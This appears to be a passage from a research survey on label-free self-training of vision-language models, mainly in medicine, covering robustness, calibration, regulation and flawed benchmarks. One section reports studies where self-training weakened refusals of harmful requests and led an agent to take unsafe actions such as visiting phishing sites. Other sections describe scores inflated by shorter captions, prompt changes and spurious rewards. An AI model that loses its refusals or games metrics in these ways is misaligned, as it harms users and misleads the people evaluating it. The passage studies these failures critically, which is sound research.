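A starting accuracy below 50% makes the problem worse when there are only two options, but it does not reliably predict whether majority voting will work. MedVLM-R1 started below 50% on both VQA-Med (44.04%) and VQA-RAD (49.00%), yet majority voting reduced its correct answers by six on VQA-Med and increased them by 21 on VQA-RAD. The loss on VQA-Med could partly be chance, since it covers only 109 questions.

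Fan and colleagues' remedy, PROSE, scores the reasoning instead of the final answer. A separate medical reward model with 8 billion parameters rates each step of a response between 0 and 1, and the lowest rating becomes the reward. A response without a readable final answer gets 0. With the average rating as the reward, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell, because many easy steps could offset a bad one. Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% before this training, 67.1% after training with majority voting and 74.0% after training with PROSE. Majority voting raised the average score but left the accuracy of the model's majority answers unchanged. PROSE needs no answer key for the test questions, but it relies on an external reward model trained for medicine.

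### Training on the questions that make up the test

Med-Evo trains on the same questions it is scored on, but never receives the answers. The result shows that a model can sometimes improve its answers to a fixed batch of cases by training on that batch, which would be useful to a hospital with a backlog of scans to sort.

This result does not show that the model has become better at reading scans in general. The training may have settled its answers on those images without changing how it would answer about the next patient. This matters in a clinic because a doctor who needs an answer today can't wait for a batch to build up, so the model would have to use weights adapted to earlier patients. Xu and colleagues could have tested whether the improvement carries over to new cases by training on half the questions and scoring the model on the other half, but they report no such split.

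Text-only work gives some reason for optimism. Fan and colleagues report that PROSE's gains carried over to datasets the model had not trained on. RSIMed, which Dai and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps its test cases entirely separate. A frozen copy of the model searches a medical library for evidence related to a labelled hospital case, then writes a new question with an answer based on that evidence. RSIMed rejects the question if further searches contradict the answer. The model then trains on the accepted questions and the labelled cases. The frozen copy aims for questions the model gets right about half the time.

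On 2,452 unseen hospital admissions with rare diseases, the 27-billion-parameter version was correct in 33.4% of cases before training, 42.1% after supervised training on labelled cases and 51.6% after the full method. The best result from GPT-5.6, which had no training for this task, was 39.9%. Training on questions written by GPT-5.5 produced a less accurate model than training on the model's own questions. One reason is the difficulty of the questions. GRPO can learn from questions that lead to a mixture of right and wrong answers, and 36% of the model's own short-answer questions did so, compared with 22% of GPT-5.5's. This agrees with HSCR's finding that a stronger model's data may not suit the model being trained.

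RSIMed still needs labelled cases to start from and a human-written library. Its check also accepts questions when the evidence is inconclusive, because Dai and colleagues wanted variety even if it meant some wrong answers. An independent audit rated 84% of the accepted questions valid.

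## Robustness where errors are costly

Hospitals need a model that answers reliably even when a scan is blurred or a question is mistyped. It should also remain reliable on scans from another hospital or machine. Its confidence should match its accuracy, so that doctors know which answers to check, and further training shouldn't weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Most of the evidence on these four requirements comes from text-only models or from models that did not train on their own signals.

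### Noisy scans and mistyped questions

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive and Calibrate*, tested 11 kinds of noise on questions from SLAKE and OmniMedVQA. Six imitate common faults in MRI, CT and X-ray images, and five alter the question. They also propose a correction that leaves the model's weights unchanged. For images it has four steps:

1. The model's own image encoder processes 100 pairs of clean scans and noisy copies.
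2. At each layer of the encoder, a program groups the resulting vectors into eight clusters for every combination of scan type and fault, with clean scans as a separate group.
3. When a new scan arrives, the program finds the nearest cluster at each layer, and the layers vote on which fault the scan has, if any.
4. If the scan is noisy, the program shifts its vector f at each layer to f + αp, where p is the main direction from noisy to clean vectors in that cluster and α is 0.05.

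For text, the model looks for errors in the question, rewrites it and checks the rewrite, doing all three ten times in parallel. It then looks at the scan, picks the best version and refines it in a second round.

The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on closed questions from SLAKE.

| Noise | Clean | Noisy | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, patient motion | 77.05 | 70.49 | 75.41 |
| MRI, aliasing (overlapping anatomy) | 77.05 | 54.10 | 60.26 |
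| MRI, banding | 77.05 | 75.41 | 77.00 |
| CT, sparse view (streaks) | 73.48 | 59.85 | 63.14 |
| CT, low dose (grain) | 73.48 | 65.91 | 67.92 |
| X-ray, patient movement | 88.89 | 80.56 | 87.50 |
| Letters deleted | 75.09 | 70.58 | 73.25 |
| Letters added | 75.09 | 73.25 | 73.43 |
| Letters swapped | 75.09 | 69.74 | 69.93 |
| Letters replaced | 75.09 | 70.48 | 71.59 |
| Unrelated sentences added | 75.09 | 58.12 | 70.85 |

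The correction helped in every case, though it recovered only about a quarter of the loss from aliasing. Some gains were also measured on few questions. The X-ray percentages are consistent with a set of 72 questions, so the correction fixed five answers there. On OmniMedVQA, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 5.5 points. Unrelated sentences did more damage than any image fault except aliasing, so a doctor's background remarks could mislead the model more than a grainy scan.

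Correcting the input has a safety advantage over retraining, because a mistake on one patient's scan can't change the answer for the next patient. But the method recognizes only the faults in its 100 pairs, and would match any other fault to the nearest of these.

Xu and colleagues did not compare models before and after self-training, so their results don't show whether self-alignment makes a model more or less sensitive to noise. Because SeVa trains on the clean picture, there is no strong reason to expect it to reduce that sensitivity.

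### Stable answers from models that ignore the scan

A model can be robust to image noise because it ignores the image. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, gave the same answer with and without the image for 84–89% of questions. The paper warns that the model's consistency when questions are reworded may partly reflect language habits.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept each question but replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one version, the two patients matched on the finding in question (both had it or neither did), and in the other they differed. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would keep its correct answer in the first version and change it in the second.

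| Model | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Correct answers changed, same status (%) | Correct answers changed, opposite status (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 |

LLaVA-Med, which belongs to the model family that HSCR and MMedPO train, answered "yes" to every question. The text-only MedGemma was more accurate than two models that received the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, although always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. The three best models clearly use the image, but each left about half of its correct answers unchanged when the X-ray showed the opposite. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored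 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Other tests gave similar results. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), replacing the image lowered MedGemma's accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.72, while conflicting text lowered every model's accuracy to between 0.17 and 0.34. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) proposes a more precise test, which removes only the lesion and controls for traces of the editing.

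How much models rely on the question's text instead of the image varies with the model and the type of question. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) found that removing the image lowered one small model's score by 6.9 points and another's by 19.6. *SurgCheck* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model answering questions about surgery could often name the action or its target from the wording alone, but needed the image for questions about spatial relations.

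### How voting could strengthen the habit

Suppose a model is asked whether X-rays show an effusion, and 70% of them do. It answers "yes" for 80% of the X-rays with an effusion and 60% of those without, so its answers depend partly on the image. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%.

With enough sampled answers, "yes" is the majority answer for nearly every X-ray. If the model is trained until it always gives that answer, it no longer uses the image, but its benchmark accuracy rises to 70%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on X-rays with and without an effusion, falls from 60% to 50%, which is chance.

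*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates voting errors caused by chance in a small sample from those that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. The second kind can persist however much data the model collects, so sampling more answers wouldn't help. Voting also can't correct a model like LLaVA-Med, because GRPO has nothing to learn from when all the answers agree.

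Methods that rank answers run a similar risk if the judge ignores the image. HSCR counters the tendency to ignore the image, but only with labelled answers. Testing a model with swapped X-rays before and after self-training would show whether this harm occurs in practice. *LiteMedCoT-VL* left its fine-tuned models out of its missing-image test because fine-tuning may change how much a model relies on the text, but self-aligned models need to be tested for that change.

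### A different hospital or scanner

Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their swaps on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from a different hospital, and each model behaved much as it had before. A reliance on text therefore seems to persist across hospitals. The study did not train any of the models, so it is little evidence of whether self-training improves accuracy across hospitals. The gains of PROSE and RSIMed on unseen cases don't show this either, because both systems are text-only.

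Test-time training could adapt a model to the new scanner, but if the scanner initially makes the model less accurate, voting is more likely to reinforce mistakes. In the noise tests, aliasing left Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 54% accuracy on closed questions, close to the level where a vote between two options is no better than chance. The new scanner could have a similar effect. Testing the model on a small labelled sample of the new scans before adapting it would reveal this problem.

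### Confidence rises whether or not accuracy does

A model is well calibrated if answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

A program sorts N answers into groups B_m of similar confidence, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in each group. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

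*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of text-only models after several kinds of label-free training. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B before and after majority-vote training on mathematics problems. Confidence is the average probability the model gives to the tokens it writes.

| Test | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | ECE |
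|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.6 → 78.2 | 91.1 → 96.2 | 0.305 → 0.180 |
| AMC | 42.5 → 57.2 | 91.2 → 95.2 | 0.487 → 0.380 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 12.1 | 91.1 → 94.3 | 0.773 → 0.822 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 → 7.5 | 91.2 → 93.7 | 0.778 → 0.862 |
| AIME 2026 | 6.3 → 6.3 | 90.8 → 93.7 | 0.846 → 0.875 |

Confidence rose by 2.5 to 5 points on every test. Calibration improved on the two easier tests only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On the hardest problems, where a warning would be most useful, the model became more confident without becoming more accurate.

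Models can also become overconfident when the reward is based on correct answers instead of self-generated signals. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO with correct answers increased a measure of Qwen3-8B's overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. One possible explanation, from *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), is that the model already gives nearly all its sampled answers with high confidence, so GRPO has no well-calibrated ones to reinforce. Both studies are text-only.

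Zhang and colleagues propose TTCL, a repair that needs no labels. The model states a confidence c with each answer and earns −(c − p)² for it, where p is the share of its sampled answers that agree. If six of ten answers agree, the best confidence to state is 0.6. The correctness reward still comes from the majority vote and affects only the reasoning and the answer, while the confidence reward affects only the stated confidence. On AIME 2024, TTCL cut the calibration error of another version of Qwen3-8B from 0.753 to 0.120 and raised its accuracy from 21.7% to 30.8%. A model calibrated on mathematics using correct answers had a calibration error of 0.730 on factual questions, which TTCL lowered to 0.290 using unlabelled factual questions.

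The method assumes that agreement indicates correctness. Zhang and colleagues prove that TTCL's calibration loss differs from the ideal one by at most 2ε, where ε is the average gap between an answer's share of the samples and its true chance of being right. For a model that answers "yes" for every X-ray, this gap can be very large, and TTCL would train the model to be certain. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues computed p from the current answers at every step, the model converged on a wrong answer on four AIME problems and its confidence rose toward 100%. TTCL reduces this risk by taking p from a slowly updated record of earlier answers, but that record can contain the same error.

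Medical vision-language models have calibration problems too. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained two such models on SLAKE using GRPO and the correct answers, and found that the models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers were right. Small networks that took the trained model's internal states just before and just after the answer as input gave better estimates of whether it was right, including on six other medical datasets. These networks learn from labelled answers, so a hospital with only unlabelled scans could not train them.

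A model could be well calibrated without basing its confidence on the scan, because it could learn which kinds of question it usually gets right and ignore the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that training could lower the calibration error of vision-language models without tying their confidence more closely to the visual input. Xie and colleagues suggest checking this directly by replacing the scan with another real scan that has a different correct answer. If the model then gets the question wrong, its confidence should fall.

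### Refusals after self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that self-training can weaken refusals. It tested Absolute Zero, a text-only method in which a model writes its own coding tasks and a computer checks its solutions by running them. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter coding model responded safely to 63.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, down from 70.5%. All the Absolute Zero models tested became less safe, although none of the training tasks was about harmful requests.

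They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer by looking at screenshots and is therefore closer to the systems discussed here. It practises on tasks that a separate generator matches to its current ability. After this training, it completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of risky test cases, up from 39.5%. It no longer refused some harmful instructions that it had refused before, and it no longer avoided phishing sites.

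Majority voting seems less harmful in this respect. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train five text-only models on mathematics problems and measured how often the models gave harmful answers to three sets of requests. The rate changed by six percentage points or less in 14 of the 15 comparisons and fell by 30 in the other. But when the training questions included other kinds of request, voting could reinforce the responses the model already tended to give, including unsafe ones.

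Small tests of refusal can easily mislead. In *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test with 10 prompts suggested that self-training had lowered a text-only model's refusal rate by 10 points. Three repetitions with 50 prompts gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. These results rule out only a change larger than about 11 points. HarmBench has 400 requests, so the seven-point drop for Absolute Zero is better supported, but it still amounts to 28 responses.

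None of these studies measured refusals in a vision-language model trained on votes about images or on its own rankings of answers. Testing the same few hundred harmful requests, some with images, before and after training would add little work to any of the methods in this field.

### Changing a medical device after clearance

In the United States, a self-updating model also has to fit rules written for products that change only occasionally. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally clears a particular version of a medical device, and the manufacturer has to make a new submission for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has also allowed manufacturers to describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, they can make those changes without a new submission. Under FDA guidance from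 2024, the plan should list the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

Med-Evo produces new weights for every batch of cases. To use it under such a plan, a manufacturer would have to set limits on these updates and define the tests that each new version must pass. Those tests need cases with known diagnoses that the model has not trained on. Self-alignment could reduce the labels needed for training, but a hospital or manufacturer would still need labels to check the result, perhaps after every update. Accuracy alone would be a poor test, since the model in the effusion example would pass with a higher score than before. Including pairs of X-rays with opposite findings would catch that failure.

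## How the gains are measured

Before any further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 23.21 on MathVision and 40.48 on MathVerse in Xu and colleagues' tests of RISE, but 25.0 and 44.2 in Wu and colleagues' tests of the frozen judge. The 3.7-point gap on MathVerse is larger than the frozen judge's gain there (2.2 to 2.6 points) and not much smaller than RISE's (4.5 points). If RISE's final MathVerse score were compared with Wu and colleagues' starting score, its gain would be less than a point.

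### One model, several starting scores

Two other reports tested the same untrained model: Alibaba's own *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* and *Qianfan-VL* (2025), which introduces a competing model.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, RISE paper | 23.21 | 40.48 | 58.70 |
| Untrained, frozen-judge paper | 25.0 | 44.2 | not reported |
| Untrained, *Qianfan-VL* | 25.95 | 44.21 | 67.20 |
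| Untrained, Alibaba | 25.1 | 49.2 | 68.2 |
| After RISE training | 28.32 | 44.95 | 61.10 |

On six of RISE's seven benchmarks, all except MathVision, Alibaba's score for the untrained model is higher than RISE's score after training. The trained model might also score higher under Alibaba's conditions, so this doesn't show that the training failed. But a better prompt might have produced part of the gain without any training. The discrepancy is much larger for Qwen3-VL-8B, which scores 27.3 on MathVision before training in the RISE paper and 53.0 in the frozen-judge paper, a gap about three times as large as RISE's gain.

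The choice of questions explains some of this. MathVision has 3,040 questions, according to *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025). Wu and colleagues used 304 of them, 19 from each of 16 topics, while the percentages in the RISE paper are consistent with a set of 2,701. A score of 25% on 304 questions has a margin of error of about five points either way, which could easily account for the 1.8-point gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but not the 26-point gap for Qwen3-VL-8B. The prompt or a length limit is a likelier cause of the larger gap, since a model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no credit for its reasoning.

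The scoring method can also create a gap. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model ends with "so the area is 12 square centimetres". A program that looks only for a boxed answer marks this wrong, while a judge model would probably accept it. If training then teaches the model to box its answers, its score rises even though its mathematics hasn't changed. RISE's evaluation uses Qwen3-Max as the judge, which should make it lenient about wording. RISE's starting scores are still the lowest in the table, so the prompt and the questions probably matter more than the scoring here.

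Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in text-only research. They checked seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardized tests did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when tested correctly. Better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could have produced the reported gains without changing any weights.

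The number of questions also determines how much a gain can be trusted. The frozen judge's largest gain on MathVision, 5.9 points, is 18 more correct answers. Half of them come from two topics, angles and solid geometry, and the model got two fewer questions about lengths right. If training corrected 40 wrong answers and made 22 correct ones wrong, chance alone could typically shift the total by about eight. RISE's gain of 5.1 points corresponds to 138 more correct answers, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

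### What CHAIR counts

CHAIR compares the objects in a caption with the objects that annotators marked in the photograph. The photographs usually come from MSCOCO, a collection with labels for 80 types of object. A program matches the caption's words, including synonyms, to those types and computes

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

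Suppose a photograph shows a bus, a car, a person and a traffic light but no bench, and the model writes: "A blue bus is parked at a stop. A car waits behind it. A person stands under a traffic light. There is a bench nearby."

| Text scored | Objects mentioned | CHAIR_i | Error under CHAIR_s? | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 5 | 1/5 = 20% | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| First two sentences | 2 | 0/2 = 0% | No | 2 of 4 |

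Stopping after two sentences gives a perfect score on both CHAIR_s and CHAIR_i, although the model is no better at recognizing objects and the caption contains less information. CHAIR_s is especially sensitive to length. If each object mention has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a caption with ten mentions has a 65% chance of containing an error, compared with 41% for a caption with five. CHAIR_i is 10% in both cases. In practice, CHAIR_i also tends to fall when captions get shorter, because models make more mistakes toward the end.

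Papers that report a drop in CHAIR should also report the average length of the captions and the share of real objects they cover. They should also use the same length limit and prompt as each other, but evidently they don't, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B before further training has a CHAIR_s of 37.1 in the TITA paper and 28.0 in *ViCrit* (2025). *ViCrit*, which trains the model to check the phrases of a caption against the image, lowered its figure to 25.2.

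Neither version of CHAIR would notice if the bus were red.

### What POPE asks, and how often its labels are wrong

POPE uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" instead of checking whether the model mentions a bench on its own. The usual version has six questions about each of 500 MSCOCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025, *RePOPE*). The absent objects are random in one variant and common across the collection in another. In the "adversarial" variant, they are objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

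The main score is usually F1, as *Generate, but Verify* (2025) notes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision P is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall R is the share of present objects for which it answers "yes". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If half the questions are about present objects, a model that always answers "yes" has P = 0.5 and R = 1, so its F1 is 67% even if it ignores the image.

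POPE's questions cover only whether an object is present, not colours, counts, positions, actions or written text. They also name the object, whereas a model writing a caption has to select what to mention. A model may include a nonexistent wall clock in a caption but still answer "no" when asked whether there is one, so POPE scores can stay flat while captions improve, as happened with APASI.

Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500 photographs used in POPE. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those with the answer "no". The original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had missed people standing behind glass. Because most of the errors are false "yes" labels, a model can get credit on POPE for wrongly saying "yes" when the photograph only shows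 something similar to the object in the question.

With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth among 17 models, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. With the original labels, all 17 models had F1 scores within 4.4 points of each other. Gains of about a point, such as those of SeVa and CSR, are hard to interpret on such a test.

Because of these errors, a model that identified every object correctly, and happened to agree with the official label in every ambiguous case, would still be marked wrong on about 5.5% of the questions, or 4.8% in the random variant. The TITA paper reports a POPE score of 96.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If that comes from the usual version, some of the model's answers must match the annotators' mistakes, which is possible because many models have trained on MSCOCO.

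*DASH* (2025) concludes that POPE is saturated, since many of the remaining false "yes" answers are label errors. Correcting the labels doesn't solve this, because many models get more than 90% of questions right for both present and absent objects. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding a benchmark with harder absent objects, such as DASH-B.

### Rewards that carry no information

A model can improve for reasons that have little to do with the training signal. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained text-only models on mathematics with GRPO, replacing the correct answers with progressively worse signals. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

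| What earns the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since half of all responses earn it at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Majority voting beat the random reward by only 5.7 points, so the total gain from voting is weaker evidence that the votes were informative than it would look on its own.

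The effect depended on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the spurious rewards, and some got worse. Part of the difference seems to come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write its reasoning as Python code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Even spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90%. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

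Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes their effect to GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which can strengthen behaviour that is already common. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to leaked test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. A third account emphasizes the model's initial strength, but that can't be the full explanation either, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of OLMo-2 identical responses with identical random rewards, and the results still differed.

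None of these studies trained a vision-language model. The risk probably applies to these models too, because Qwen2.5-VL contains a Qwen2.5 language model, and Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B improved even when they rewarded wrong answers. They recommend testing new rewards on several model families. Wu and colleagues tested the frozen judge on only one model from another family, GLM-4.1V-9B, since InternVL3-8B also contains a Qwen2.5 language model. Voting did not clearly help GLM-4.1V-9B, while the frozen judge raised its scores on MathVision and DynaMath by more than two points each. This is modest evidence that the judge itself contributes to the gains.

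### Training without the picture

Studies of vision-language models need a further control in which the images are hidden during training. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K with GRPO and correct answers. They ran each condition with three random seeds and tested every model with the real images. The untrained model scored 17.5%.

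| Shown with each training question | Gain (points) | Share of the gain with real images |
|---|---|---|
| The real image | 23.8 | 100% |
| A text description of the image | 17.1 | 72% |
| No image | 13.7 | 57% |
| A grey rectangle | 12.5 | 52% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey rectangles in place of the training images produced 78% of the full gain. The models used the images during the test, since no condition gained more than five points when the test images were hidden too. They had therefore become better at answering questions about images without learning from images. Better formatting isn't the main reason, because the shares of the gain were about the same on questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer.

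MM-UPT and the frozen judge also train on Geometry3K, so much of their gain may likewise not depend on the diagrams. The exact shares may differ because their rewards come from votes instead of an answer key.

Longer training can worsen the model's visual perception. In two 400-step runs with real images, the benchmark score rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but accuracy at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinates fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The plot test uses pairs of plots that share a question but have different answers, and the model must get both right, so giving the same answer to both scores zero.

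Ye and colleagues also measured how much of a benchmark score survives without the image:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. For the untrained 3B model, ρ_blind is 0.27 on the visual benchmark BLINK and 0.66 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. The model can therefore achieve about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy on MathVerse without the diagram, although that benchmark was meant to test diagram reading.

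The control can also show that a gain depends on vision. Ye and colleagues made plots with questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" On denser plots than it had trained on, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. In the control, training with grey rectangles for 30 steps produced essentially none of this gain in any of four seeds.

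*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) also argues that benchmark gains alone can't show whether vision or reasoning has improved. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models trained to act in four environments. The image encoder's output hardly became more informative, but the language model attended to it more. Reinforcement learning may therefore help a model use visual information it already encodes, provided that it needs the image to earn the reward.

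### The controls a study needs

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same base model, prompt and scoring before and after | A better prompt would have given the same gain |
| A random reward, or a reward for format only | Any reward would have worked |
| Training on the correct answers | The self-generated signal captures only part of the possible gain |
| Several random seeds | The gain is luck |
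| Questions used for neither training nor tuning | The method fits its own test |
| A run with the images hidden | The gain has nothing to do with vision |
| Checkpoints late in training | Collapse comes after the last measurement |

In the frozen-judge paper, Wu and colleagues used the first and third of these controls and part of the fifth. They evaluated every method in the same way, trained a version on correct answers, and tested the models on charts as well as mathematics. Training on votes about GeoQA questions raised the average mathematics score by 1.4 points but lowered the ChartQA score from 85.7 to 82.6. Training with the frozen judge raised the ChartQA score to 86.3. Wu and colleagues gave one score per setting and reported no runs with random rewards or hidden images.

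Late checkpoints take a lot of compute to reach, but RISE shows why they matter. Without its supervisor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B appeared stable after 40 updates but had collapsed by 60. The full method was still stable at 60, where the reported results end, but some text-only models collapsed only after about 1,000 steps.

### Testing the signal itself

Researchers can also check the training signal directly against correct answers kept out of training, as Wu and colleagues did for a batch of Geometry3K questions. The answer the frozen judge ranked highest was right for 40.2% of the questions before training and 50.3% after, somewhat more often than the most frequent answer was. The judge's weights never changed, so its apparent improvement came from having better answers to choose from. A fair comparison of judges should therefore give them all the same answers.

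VL-RewardBench tests judges on pairs of answers with a known preference, so guessing scores 50%. The judge that Li and colleagues built from Qwen3-VL-32B scored 72.4%, which is closer to guessing than to full agreement. Their small judge became better at choosing captions while its benchmark score fell, so a higher score did not necessarily mean a more useful judge.

One reason for such reversals, according to Weng and Huang (2026) in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, is that the score depends on which wrong answers the test contains. They asked models to choose between a true statement about a video and one of two kinds of false statement. For example, if some jars are partly hidden when a phone first appears, one false statement denies that the phone ever appears, and the other says that the jars are fully visible. Models that write answers mostly make the second kind of mistake. Choosing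 a judge by its accuracy on the first kind lowered accuracy on the second by 8.9 points.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on whether it reasons in writing before answering. One test paired the same two statements with each of two videos, and each statement was true of only one video. Three of four models got both videos right less than 10% of the time when they answered immediately, and 70–100% of the time when they reasoned first. On natural videos, reasoning first brought no significant gain, and it lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 23.5 points on statements denying an event. A judge's score is therefore most informative when the test uses the trained model's own mistakes and the same prompt as in training.

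### Model size

Most of these experiments use open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Within that range, a model's starting score seems to predict its gain better than its size. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the six models that started below 40 on MathVision, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gained 3.2 to 5.9 points. The two that started near 50, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, gained 0.5 and 2.6 points.

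The evidence from larger models concerns a different kind of training. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes models of up to 235 billion parameters. A preliminary version of the largest model answered each question 16 times, and Alibaba dropped the questions that the model never got right. For each model in the family, Alibaba also removed questions that the model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. RISE filters its questions in a similar way, by agreement. But while the Qwen models' own answers helped select the questions, the rewards came from fixed rules, from running code, or from judges that compared the response with a reference answer.

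Votes would probably be more accurate at that size, since the 235B model scores 66.5 on MathVision even without extended reasoning. But its answers would also be unanimous more often, and a unanimous vote gives GRPO no training signal. It is unclear whether larger models would learn more from the images. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, training on grey rectangles instead of real images produced 52% of the gain at 3 billion parameters and 78% at 7 billion, but the larger model trained on real images also became slightly better at finding points in a plot.
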